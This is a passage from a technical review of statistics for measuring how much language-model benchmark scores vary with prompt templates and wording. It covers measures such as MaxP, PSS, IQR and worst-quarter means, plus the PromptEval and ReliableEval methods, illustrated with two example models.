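Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who needs it. For a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product, they propose the best template score, which they call MaxP. For a company presenting a new model they propose the average over all templates, AvgP, partly because it reduces the effect of outliers. An average measures performance and not dispersion, though, so they add a "saturation" score based on the gap between the two:

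$$\text{Sat} = 1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP}).$$

A saturation near 1 means that the average template does almost as well as the best. The combined performance score is the product

$$\text{CPS} = \text{Sat} \times \text{MaxP},$$

which they recommend for choosing a model for a platform with many applications, where the model has to be both good and steady.

A has a best score of 0.83 and an average of 0.768, which gives a saturation of 0.938 and a combined score of 0.779. B has a best score of 0.88 and an average of 0.750, which gives a saturation of 0.870 and a combined score of 0.766. B has the higher best score, but A is higher on the other three measures. The table compares the gap between best and average with the other measures. Its last column gives the effect of one template that scores $R$ below the other $n-1$, which all have the same score.

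| Measure | A | B | A without its worst template | Effect of one low template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.05 | $R$ |
| SD | 0.132 | 0.082 | 0.014 | $R/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Average difference between pairs | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.017 | $2R/n$ |
| Best minus average | 0.062 | 0.130 | 0.024 | $R/n$ |

The gap between best and average is the measure least affected by a low outlier, but a high outlier affects it strongly. If one template scores $R$ above $n-1$ equal ones, the gap is $R(n-1)/n$, nearly the whole spread. A model that scored 0.80 on eleven templates and 0.35 on the twelfth would have a gap of 0.04, while one that scored 0.35 on eleven and 0.80 on the twelfth would have a gap of 0.41, though both have the same spread and SD. The gap therefore suits a developer who can look for the best template and wants to know how much that search matters, but not someone worried about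 rare failures, since A's failing template lowers its saturation by only 0.04.

On a rhyming task tested by Mizrahi and colleagues, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place among 16 models by best score, at 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 across instructions. Their combined scores are 0.32 and 0.30. For Falcon to average 0.17, at most 23% of the instructions can have reached 0.74 and more than half must have scored below 0.37, so a user with an ordinary instruction would have had poor results.

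The combined score is hard to recommend as a single summary because it can fall when a model improves on one template and gets no worse on any other. Suppose twelve templates average 0.50 and the best scores 0.80, for a combined score of 0.56. If the best template improves to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the average rises slightly, but the combined score falls to 0.55. The best score also tends to rise as a researcher tests more templates, so saturation depends on the number of templates in a way that the average pairwise difference does not.

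In *Evalita-LLM*, Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) apply the same best, average and combined scores to a set of Italian tasks, with six templates per multiple-choice task and four per text-generation task. They also calculate each template's lowest, highest and average score across models, which helps show whether a template is bad for every model or only for one. During development they discarded templates that none of their six test models handled well. This is sensible when building a benchmark, but it removes low scores, so the remaining variation is probably smaller than a less carefully chosen set of templates would produce.

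### PromptSensiScore and changes on single items

All the measures so far start from template scores, so they miss changes that cancel out between items. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, apply the pairwise difference to each item instead. Let $Y_i$ be the model's result on an item under template $i$, either 1 for right and 0 for wrong or a quality score between 0 and 1. The item's score is

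$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}|Y_i-Y_j|}{n(n-1)/2},$$

and PromptSensiScore, or PSS, is the average of $S$ over all items. For right-or-wrong results, PSS is the chance that two randomly chosen templates disagree about a randomly chosen item.

If $k$ of the $n$ templates give a right answer to an item, $k(n-k)$ pairs disagree, so

$$S = \frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The sample variance of $k$ ones and $n-k$ zeros is $k(n-k)/[n(n-1)]$, so PSS is twice the average within-item variance. It therefore contains the same information as a variance decomposition that counts prompt effects item by item.

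Like that decomposition, PSS can be large when the spread is zero. If a model answers twelve items under twelve templates and misses a different item under each, every template scores 11/12, so the spread and the SD are both zero. But 11 of the 66 pairs of templates disagree on each item, which gives a PSS of 0.167. PSS is never smaller than the average pairwise difference between template scores, because two templates whose scores differ by some amount must disagree on at least that share of items. A's PSS must therefore be at least 0.090 and B's at least 0.098. Any excess comes from changes that cancel out.

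Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness, but note that some uses, such as coding assistants, may need more. With twelve templates, a PSS of 0.1 could mean either that 60% of items get a different result under one template than under the other eleven, or that 18% of items are split evenly between right and wrong. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) still uses the measure, with the same twelve templates, and describes it as running from 0 to 1. It can reach 1 only with two templates. With twelve, an evenly split item has 36 disagreeing pairs out of 66, so the maximum is 0.55.

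PSS also depends on accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right has few items on which its results can differ between templates. If its average accuracy over twelve templates is 96%, its PSS can't exceed 0.084, so it passes the 0.1 threshold however unstable its few errors are. Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models and found that on three easier benchmarks, sensitivity fell roughly in a straight line as average performance rose. They interpreted this as models achieving both high performance and low sensitivity. Some of that relationship follows from how PSS is calculated, and a fairer comparison would use models with similar accuracy. Sensitivity also varied with the task. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on a benchmark of common-sense questions but was the most sensitive of the eight on competition mathematics.

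The human marks collected by Hua and colleagues allow a rough PSS for newer models. Besides the share of questions whose verdict never changed, they report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between the twelve templates beyond what chance would produce. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the two measures are related by

$$\text{PSS} = (1-\kappa)\times 2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the overall share of right answers. The last factor is at most 0.5. Kappa was 0.81 for the six benchmarks combined, so PSS was at most 0.093, just inside Zhuo and colleagues' threshold. On GPQA Diamond, where 48% of verdicts changed at least once, it was between 0.08 and 0.16. That could fall on either side of the threshold, and a user who asked one such question in two ways could easily get a right answer and a wrong one. The combined figure covers Gemma-2 on three benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini on the other three, so it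 is not a score for either model.

PSS needs to know which answers are correct, and it ignores a change from one wrong answer to another. Errica and colleagues avoid both limits in classification tasks by using the entropy of the predicted classes. For a text $x$ with $C$ possible classes, their sensitivity is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x),$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of rephrasings under which the model chooses class $c$. It is 0 if every rephrasing gives the same class and 1 if the predictions are spread evenly over all classes. Because the formula doesn't use the correct answer, a developer can calculate it on unlabelled user data, but a model can also get a perfect 0 by always making the same mistake. With a short instruction, Llama-3-70B had an average sensitivity of 0.127 when sorting questions by the kind of answer they asked for, and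 0.043 when sorting scientific texts into seven fields. Its F1 score, which is close to accuracy here, was 0.85 on the questions and 0.63 on the scientific texts, so it was steadier on the task it did worse.

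## Trimmed ranges, quantiles and averages of the worst templates

A's standard deviation is large because it includes the score of 0.35 from one template. A researcher can leave out the extreme scores to describe how a model does with an ordinary template, or average only the lowest scores to describe how badly it can do.

### Four measures for A and B

The simplest change to the spread is a trimmed range, which removes a fixed number of templates from each end and takes the range of the rest. Removing one from each end leaves A's scores between 0.78 and 0.82 and B's between 0.65 and 0.85.

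The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the scores. One way to compute it is to subtract the median of the lower half of the sorted scores from the median of the upper half. These medians are 0.795 and 0.815 for A, and 0.685 and 0.815 for B.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their own median. A's median is 0.805. Six of its twelve templates score 0.005 away from it, three 0.015, two 0.025, and the bad one 0.455. The middle two distances are 0.005 and 0.015, so the MAD is their average, 0.010. The MAD would be the same if the bad template scored 0.05 or 0.75.

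The mean of the worst quarter is the average of the three lowest of the twelve scores. Unlike the other three measures, it is a level of accuracy, so a higher value is better.

| Measure | A | B | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range without the lowest and highest template | 0.04 | 0.20 | The second-lowest and second-highest scores |
| IQR | 0.02 | 0.13 | The scores around the two quartiles |
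| MAD | 0.010 | 0.065 | The typical distance from the median |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 0.640 | 0.647 | The three lowest scores |

B varies 5 to 6.5 times as much as A on the first three measures, although its spread is only about half as large as A's. The two models are almost equal on the last measure.

The MAD also helps detect outliers. For normally distributed scores it is about 0.67 times the SD, so multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to the SD. The rescaled MAD is 0.096 for B, close to its SD of 0.082, but 0.015 for A, whose SD is 0.132. A difference that large means a few extreme templates account for most of the SD. A's worst template lies about 31 rescaled MADs below the median, and calculating this doesn't require deciding beforehand which template to leave out.

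With few templates, the IQR depends on how the software defines a quartile. Two common interpolation rules give B an IQR of 0.115 and 0.145, on either side of the 0.13 in the table, and give A 0.015 and 0.025. A paper should therefore name its rule or list the scores. Scores on a 50-item benchmark move in steps of 0.02, so templates can tie, and if more than half of them have the same score, the MAD is zero whatever the other scores are.

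Sampling noise alone, with an SD of 0.020 as in the earlier example, would produce an IQR of about 0.027, which is larger than A's IQR of 0.02.

If a study trims a fixed number of templates, the spread still depends on how many it started with. If scores are normally distributed, the range without the top and bottom template averages about 2.2 SDs with 12 templates and 4.3 with 100. The IQR leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so it settles near 1.35 SDs as templates are added. It is therefore better for comparing studies that use different numbers of templates.

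### How many failures each measure tolerates

The breakdown point of a statistic is the share of values that must be wrong before the statistic can move arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, the spread and the SD, because one wrong value is enough. The median has a breakdown point of one half, since it stays within the range of the good values as long as they are the majority.

Accuracy stays between 0 and 1, so no template score can move arbitrarily far. A more useful question is how many templates have to fail before a statistic shows the failure. Suppose that some of twelve templates score 0.35 and the rest score 0.80.

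| Failing templates | Spread | Range without lowest and highest | IQR | MAD | Mean of worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.35 |

A high breakdown point, which textbooks usually present as a virtue, is useful when the extreme values are recording errors. When they are real failures, it lets more templates fail before anyone notices. Here the IQR stays at zero when two of the twelve templates lose 45 points, and the MAD stays at zero even when five do. In *Statistical Inference*, Zuev similarly calls the median "too insensitive" to changes in the values.

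### Trimming for typical variation, averaging the tail for risk

The main objection to trimming is that it can remove a failure that users will encounter. If users' prompts were spread evenly over A's twelve templates, one prompt in twelve would use the template that scores 0.35, and reporting only the trimmed range of 0.04 would hide this.

Printing the discarded templates' scores beside the trimmed range solves this problem. For A, the report would give a range of 0.78 to 0.82 over ten templates, with 0.35 and 0.83 removed. For B, it would give 0.65 to 0.85, with 0.62 and 0.88 removed. Readers can then see that A's 0.35 is far from its other scores, while B's removed scores are close to the rest. The report should also include the wording of the removed templates and any findings from inspecting their outputs. With these additions, a trimmed range describes typical variation well without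 hiding outliers.

Averaging the worst scores summarises risk in a number that can be compared across models, which a trimmed range with a note doesn't do. Banks use the same measure, called expected shortfall, for losses on their worst days. The mean of the worst quarter of scores reflects how bad the low scores are, which a quantile doesn't, and depends less on any one template than the minimum does.

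Its weakness is that the researcher has to choose the share. Averaging the worst two templates gives 0.565 for A and 0.635 for B, so B looks safer. Averaging the worst four gives 0.680 for A and 0.660 for B, so A looks safer. The order changes around the worst quarter, where the two are nearly tied. The researcher should therefore fix the share before seeing the scores and report the minimum as well, since an average of 0.640 could come from three templates near 0.64 or, as with A, from one very low score and two ordinary ones. These averages are also slightly too low when researchers use the same items to identify the worst templates and to score them. The split into halves described earlier corrects this too.

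### Low quantiles need many templates

The 5% quantile, the score below which 5% of templates fall, can be a good compromise between the minimum and the middle of the distribution only when the set of templates is large. With ten templates, each one is 10% of the set, so the 5% quantile is either the minimum or a value interpolated between the two lowest scores. For A's twelve templates, one common rule gives 0.35 and another gives 0.59, though no template scored close to 0.59. For B, whose scores are evenly spaced, the same rules give 0.62 and 0.64.

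A researcher who only wants a cautious bound can use the lowest observed score, provided there are enough templates. By the calculation already used for rare failures, the chance that at least one of $n$ random templates scores at or below the true 5% quantile is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 40% for 10 templates, 46% for 12 and 64% for 20. It first reaches 95% at 59 templates. With 59 random templates, the researcher can be 95% confident that the lowest score is at or below the true 5% quantile.

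The lowest of 59 scores only gives a bound on the quantile and may be far below it. Even with 100 random templates, the 5% quantile is still quite uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval for it runs from the second-lowest score to the eleventh-lowest. Scoring 100 templates on every item also takes a hundred times as much compute as an ordinary evaluation.

### How PromptEval estimates quantiles from few answers

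*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes PromptEval, a method that reduces this computation by running the model on a small share of the template-item pairs and predicting the results for the rest. It adapts item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who answered different questions, with templates in place of students.

Each template $i$ has a parameter $\theta_i$ for how well the model does with it, and each item $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$. The probability of a right answer is

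$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

With a template at $\theta = 1$, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. With a template at $\theta = 0$, its chances are 50% and 12%.

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every template and every item its own free parameter. It has many parameters to estimate from few answers, so the other versions compute $\theta_i$ as a weighted sum of the template's features. These features can be counts of elements such as colons and line breaks, or an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text's meaning. Templates with similar features then get similar parameters, so answers collected with one template help estimate the parameter of another.

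The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose which pairs to run. At each step, the algorithm picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then an item with the fewest answers among those not yet paired with that template. Purely random choice would leave some templates with hardly any answers.
2. Fit the parameters to the observed answers by logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
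3. Estimate each template's score by using the real answers where they exist and predicted probabilities elsewhere:

$$\hat{S}_i=\frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\ \text{observed}}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\ \text{unobserved}}\hat{p}_{ij}\right),$$

where $J$ is the number of items and $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the predicted chance of a right answer.

4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles. With 100 templates, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest estimate.

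Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 50% quantile as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as low-end performance for a user who knows nothing about prompt writing. This holds only if the templates resemble what such people write. The 100 templates they used for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, came from a procedure that swaps separators, spaces and similar elements. An expert would also reword the instruction, and few beginners would put a comma between every two words, as one of the templates does. It is safer to describe the 5% quantile as the score of the fifth-worst of these 100 templates.

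### How accurate the estimates are

The main claim is that PromptEval can accurately estimate the quantiles over 100 templates on MMLU with a budget of two ordinary evaluations. The paper's conclusion, which covers several benchmarks, gives the budget as two to four. MMLU has about 14,000 items in 57 subjects, or roughly 246 per subject, so a budget of two evaluations allows about five items per subject for each template. The raw average of five answers can only be a multiple of 0.2, and the lowest of 100 such averages would be far below the worst template's true accuracy. Accurate estimates on this budget therefore require some way of sharing information between templates.

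To test the method, Maia Polo and colleagues took complete data, hid most of the answers and compared the estimated quantiles with the true ones. Besides MMLU, they used the LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard results released by Mizrahi and colleagues, which have 136 to 259 templates per task. They estimated the quantiles from 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 answers per task, and repeated each test with five random selections. On MMLU, 200 answers are on average 0.81% of all template-question pairs.

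Every version of the method had smaller errors than raw averages. Estimates of the median were accurate with only 200 answers, but extreme quantiles were usually hard to estimate and needed more. The main claim is therefore best supported for the middle of the distribution and least supported for the 5% quantile, which matters most to someone worried about failures. Embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks, but counts of punctuation and other surface features did poorly on LMENTRY. Errors were higher on the MMLU subjects with the most items, where the same budget covers a smaller share of the template-item pairs.

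Maia Polo and colleagues give exact errors for another experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of four models using 100 different judging prompts. They measured error as the average gap between the true and estimated scores after sorting both lists. With about 2% of the judgements, raw averages were off by 0.065 to 0.077, depending on the model. The Rasch version was off by 0.017 to 0.031, and the embedding version by 0.012 to 0.014. In the complete data, the ranking of the four models changed under 36% of the judging prompts.

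When Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the main tests with a fifth of the templates, PromptEval still did better than raw averages, but by a smaller margin. Spreading 200 answers over 20 templates gives each template ten items instead of two, so there is less to gain from prediction. With twelve templates, it is simpler to run them all.

### Whether the model could smooth away an outlier

Suppose one of 100 templates truly scores 0.35 and the other 99 score 0.80, on a benchmark of 250 items. With a budget of two ordinary evaluations, each template has answers to five items. If the bad template's features look ordinary, the feature-based version will predict about 0.80 for the 245 items it hasn't seen, and the template's expected estimate is

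$$\frac{5\times 0.35+245\times 0.80}{250}=0.79.$$

The outlier has disappeared. The method can do much better if the failure is associated with a feature that several templates share, such as an unusual separator, because the answers from all those templates then count as evidence.

The Rasch version doesn't tie a template's estimate to its neighbours, but it estimates each template's score from only five answers. A template that scores 0.80 gets two or fewer of five right about 6% of the time, so about six of the 99 good templates would look as bad as the failing one. Du and colleagues also found that prompt rankings can be highly unstable, especially when the evaluation budget is small.

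The Rasch model also can't represent a template that fails only on certain items, such as those with long answer options, because it gives the better of two templates the better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the same restriction for language models taking a benchmark. It places language models and items as points in a shared space and adds a term for the distance between them, so that a language model can do unusually well or badly on particular items.

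The restriction harms a template's estimated average less than it harms the predictions for individual items. When the Rasch model has a free parameter for each template, fitting it by maximum likelihood makes the predicted number of right answers on the observed items equal the actual number. A template that fails completely on 40% of items will therefore look generally poor, and its estimated average will be about right if enough randomly chosen items are observed. The predictions for individual items will still be wrong, so they can't show which items cause the failure. Errors in the average are more likely to come from sparse data and shared features.

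Good overall fit doesn't show that a statistical model predicts outlier templates well. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) fitted a Rasch model to language models' benchmark answers and predicted held-out answers with an average AUC of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time. Versions with more parameters per question did no better, probably because there were too few language models to estimate the extra parameters. But the respondents were language models, not templates, and an average over all answers can be good even if the predictions for one respondent are useless. PromptEval's error measure is also an average, so an error of 0.45 on one template in 100 adds only 0.0045 to it. The proof that PromptEval's quantile estimates converge on the true values assumes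 that the logistic model is correct, so it gives no guarantee for templates that don't follow that model.

A single outlier would not show up in the 5% quantile even if the estimates were perfect. With 100 templates, the four lowest could all score zero without changing the fifth-lowest. PromptEval works well for describing most of a large set of templates, but finding rare failures requires full runs of the suspicious ones. A sensible approach is to use PromptEval on the whole set, then run the templates with the lowest estimates and a few with unusual features on every item.

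### What 100 templates showed on MMLU

To get complete data, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. When scores were averaged over the 57 subjects, the spreads were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. But within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points.

Much of the subject-level spread could be noise. With 250 items and a 20% disagreement rate between templates, 100 equally good templates would have an expected spread of 10 points. The same calculation for all 14,000 items gives 1.3 points. The subject-level spreads are therefore weak evidence of large template effects, but this doesn't show that they are pure noise, because the actual disagreement rate may be lower.

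A better test is whether the same templates do well in different subjects. The researchers ranked the templates within each subject and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Random rankings across 57 subjects would give about 0.02. The lowest value for any model was 0.06, and most were between 0.10 and 0.29, so templates have real but usually modest effects. Gemma-7B-it had the highest value, 0.45, followed by Mistral-7B-v0.1 with 0.35. For these two models, the best-ranked template was the odd one with commas throughout, another sign that strange formats aren't always bad.

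Agreement between models was low in every subject, at most about 0.25. No template was best for all models, so a researcher can't assume that templates that are weak for one model are weak for another.

### ReliableEval and the number of templates

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) ask how many randomly chosen prompt variants are enough to estimate the mean and variance of a model's scores. They call an evaluation reliable if each estimate is within 0.01 of its true value with a probability of at least 0.9. They run a reference model on 100 variants, treat the results as the truth, and draw smaller and smaller subsets to find the smallest size that still meets this standard. They then test the other models on that many variants and recommend reporting the scores in a box plot showing the median and interquartile range.

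The 0.01 margin is strict for the mean but places almost no constraint on the variance. The largest variance Lior and colleagues report for any model on their three benchmarks is 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would fall within the margin. In practice, the number of variants therefore depends on the mean. By the usual normal approximation, estimating the mean to within the margin takes about six templates when the SD is 0.014, as among A's eleven ordinary templates, and about 180 when it is 0.082, as for B.

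The choice of reference model matters for the same reason. On MMLU, the variances of the five tested models, which included GPT-4o, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Grok-3, ranged from less than 0.00005 to 0.0031 (SDs from under 0.01 to about 0.06). Using a low-variance reference model would lead to far too few templates for a high-variance one. Lior and colleagues show that the small Llama-3.1-8B gives a safe upper limit for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but that is one pair from the same family. They also report that convergence rates differ between models. The reference runs are expensive. Running Llama-3.3-70B cost $420 across the experiments, and each of the other four models cost between $60 and $100.

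Some of the measured variation comes from the choice of test questions rather than the wording of the prompt. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each prompt variant used a different random sample of 1,000 from about 4,000 questions. At an accuracy of 0.4, this sampling alone would produce a variance of about 0.0002. Four of the five models had variances of only 0.0001 to 0.0003 on SimpleQA, so sampling could explain most of their variation.

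Lior and colleagues criticise PromptEval for assuming right-or-wrong scores, which limits its use for generated text. Maia Polo and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting a threshold that turns a graded score into right or wrong, and they used one in the judging experiment. ReliableEval works with any score, but it runs each variant on the whole benchmark or a large sample of it. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* doesn't address low quantiles either, because it estimates how well a prompt selected by a search will do on new items. An independent test of PromptEval on templates with known, rare failures would be more useful than another measurement of its average error.

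## Deciding whether a model is reliable, and what to report

Which of A and B is more reliable depends on whether they will be used with a single template that a developer keeps for years, in a product whose users word their own prompts, or in a comparison of models.

### Choosing a summary for the use

A developer with one fixed template needs that template's score on items that weren't used to choose it. B is the better model for this purpose, because its best template scored 0.88 and A's best scored 0.83. Both figures are probably a little high, since each is the highest of twelve scores. The scores of A's eleven ordinary templates are indistinguishable, so any of these templates would probably score about 0.81 on new items. The other templates matter only if the fixed one is likely to change, for example when a colleague adds an instruction or new software lays out the options differently.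 In that case, it is worth testing the most likely changes and looking at the lowest score.

When users write their own prompts, the median is the score a typical template gets, and the IQR shows how much ordinary differences in wording change the score. The share of templates below a required score shows how common failure is. If some layouts are more popular than others, each template should be weighted by how often it is used.

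Evaluators should judge a model by its minimum score across templates when failure under one template is serious and good results under others can't make up for it. A clinic that phrases every request in the same house style might use the bad template every time and never find out that another wording works. Evaluators should also use the minimum when someone may deliberately choose a wording that makes the model fail. The minimum matters much less for a tool that suggests films, because users can see a bad answer and ask again.

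A researcher comparing two models needs the difference between their scores on each template, and measures of dispersion don't provide it. A's average lead over B is 0.018 however the scores are paired, but from the two sorted lists, A could be ahead on as few as six of the twelve templates or as many as nine. Readers can find the actual number only if the report shows which score belongs to which template.

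### The verdicts on A and B

| Measure | A | B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.48 | 0.26 | B |
| SD | 0.132 | 0.082 | B |
| Minimum | 0.35 | 0.62 | B |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 0.640 | 0.647 | Nearly tied |
| Average difference between pairs | 0.090 | 0.098 | A, narrowly |
| Range without the lowest and highest template | 0.04 | 0.20 | A |
| IQR | 0.02 | 0.13 | A |
| Median | 0.805 | 0.750 | A |

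B does better on the measures that depend most on extreme templates, and A on those that give extreme templates little or no weight. The number of wins in the last column is meaningless, because adding another trimmed range to the table would give A another win.

A required minimum score is often more useful than any of these measures because it reflects what the product needs. If the product needs an accuracy of at least 0.70, A fails on one of the twelve templates and B fails on three. If it needs only 0.60, A still fails on one and B fails on none. The choice of model can therefore depend on the requirement, which the developer should set before seeing the scores.

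Twelve templates give only a rough idea of how often a model fails. If they are a random sample of the templates people use, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 0% to 26% for no failures, 0.2% to 38% for one, and 5% to 57% for three. These intervals overlap so much that a researcher can't tell from these counts which model fails more often. With eight failures in 100 templates, the interval would narrow to about 4% to 15%. If the researcher picked the templates by hand, these intervals don't apply and the result is only a count of failures on those templates.

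Noise also affects the count when some scores are close to the requirement. One of B's templates scored exactly 0.70, and two others scored 0.67 and 0.72. With another 250 items, B's count could easily be two or five. A's would almost certainly stay at one, because its other templates all scored at least 0.78.

### The case for judging by the worst wording

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue that evaluations should report the worst result across different wordings of the same request. Ordinary users can't be expected to master prompt writing, and someone with a single question has no marked answers to use in finding the best wording. They also point out that real requests, unlike templates, rarely separate the instruction from its content.

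Cao and colleagues started from a shortened version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests to chat models. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. Seven models answered all eleven wordings. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the chance that the model's answer was better, so 50% means equal quality. For every request, they took the lowest, highest and average of the eleven results, then averaged each figure over all requests.

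| Model | Worst wording (%) | Average (%) | Best wording (%) | Gap (points) | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 | 32.2 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 | 34.4 | 12.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 | 38.1 | 13.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 | 45.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 |
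| Gemma-1.1-7B | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 | 53.7 | 19.1 |

Llama-2-70B-chat, the best-known case, scored 54.86% with the best wording of each request and 9.38% with the worst, a gap of 45.48 points. All seven models are old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

The gap and the SD rank the seven models in the same order, but the worst score ranks them differently. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would mean choosing Gemma-1.1-2B, which has the lowest average and the second-lowest worst score. Gemma-1.1-7B has the second-highest worst score despite having the largest gap. The data therefore support reporting the worst score, as Cao and colleagues recommend, more than reporting the gap.

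The gap also depends on the number of wordings, as it does for templates. Cao and colleagues recalculated it for Llama-2-70B-chat with every possible subset of their eleven wordings. On average it was 16.3 points with two wordings, 33.6 with five, 44.2 with ten and 45.5 with eleven. The gap was still rising at eleven, though they consider ten paraphrases enough because the curve levels off. The gap with eleven wordings was 2.79 times the gap with two, almost exactly the ratio expected for normally distributed scores (2.81). If that pattern continued, twenty wordings would give a gap of about 54 points, or a little less because scores can't fall below 0%.

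The average pairwise difference between wordings of the same request deserves more attention than it has had. If two people word a request differently, their chances of getting an answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's differ by about 16 points on average. This describes ordinary use better than the 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings does.

### Whether anyone can predict the worst wording

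Developers could tolerate a few bad wordings if they could recognise them in advance and rewrite them. Cao and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and none worked well.

They first checked whether different models fail on the same wordings. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on about 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. Random choice among eleven wordings would give 0.8% and 9%, so the overlap is only slightly above chance. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.24 for all seven models, compared with about 0.14 for random rankings.

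Cao and colleagues then looked within a single model for signs of which wording would work better. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text, had little or no correlation with performance on about 45% of requests for the Llama models. On the rest, the correlation was positive about as often as negative. A small network trained on Llama-2-7B-chat's internal activations did little better than chance at picking the better of two wordings. Models asked which of two wordings would get a better response were right 50% to 53% of the time. Even when choosing between the best and worst wordings of a request, they were right at most 59% of the time.

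These results are a good reason to test wordings rather than guess which will fail, but they are weaker evidence that the wordings cause the failures. If a model's answers or the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, one of the eleven wordings will score lowest even if wording has no effect. Running the same wording eleven times would show how much of the gap comes from this variation.

### Worst template or worst wording for each item

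The 9.38% for Llama-2-70B-chat is a different kind of minimum from A's 0.35. A's figure is the score of one template on all items. Cao and colleagues let the worst wording change from one request to the next, which can only lower the result. If $s_{ij}$ is the score on item $j$ with template $i$, and there are $J$ items, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\min_i s_{ij}\ \le\ \min_i\ \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}s_{ij}.$$

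The left side averages each item's lowest score across the templates, and the right side is the average score of the single worst template. An item's lowest score can't be higher than its score under that template, so the left side can't be higher than the right. By the same reasoning, the average of each item's highest score is at least as high as the best single template's average.

The two sides can differ greatly. In the earlier example, where each of twelve templates missed a different one of twelve items, the spread was zero. But every item has one template that fails on it, so the items' worst results average 0, their best results average 1, and the gap is 1, the largest possible.

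A user would see the 9.38% only if they happened to pick the worst of the eleven wordings for every request. Someone who picked at random would get 29.18% on average. The lower figure is useful to someone who needs every answer to hold up under any phrasing, but it is far too pessimistic as a forecast of ordinary use.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* draws the same distinction, calling template-level variation global and item-level variation local. It also measures how much of the item-level gap the template-level gap misses:

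$$\rho = 1-\frac{\text{template-level gap}}{\text{item-level gap}}.$$

The value is 0 if one template is best on every item and another is worst on every item. It approaches 1 if the best and worst templates change from item to item. The average was 54% over eleven test datasets and four base models, with several training methods for each. It was above 70% on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one text follows from another, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few templates did badly on nearly all items. The spread therefore captures most of the sensitivity on HellaSwag but misses most of it on ANLI.

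The thesis concludes that researchers should measure robustness mainly at item level. That is right for anyone who cares about consistent answers to individual questions, but the item-level gap has the same weakness as the spread. With right-or-wrong scoring, it equals the share of items whose result changes at least once. In the hand-marked answers from *Flaw or Artifact?*, 27% of questions changed verdict over twelve templates, so the item-level gap would be 0.27. A question answered wrongly on one of the twelve templates counts as much as one answered wrongly on six, and adding templates can raise the gap but never lower it.

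For its main results, the thesis therefore uses the variance of each item's scores across all the templates. It includes only items that the model gets right under at least one template, because otherwise a model could look robust by failing the same items every time.

The choice of level changed which training method looked best. One method, Prompt-TIES, computes a separate training update for each template and leaves out the parts that conflict with the majority. On the two smallest models, it and a close variant roughly halved the item-level variance compared with the other methods, but they did not have the best worst-template scores. The spread or the minimum alone would not have shown this reduction, which was their main effect.

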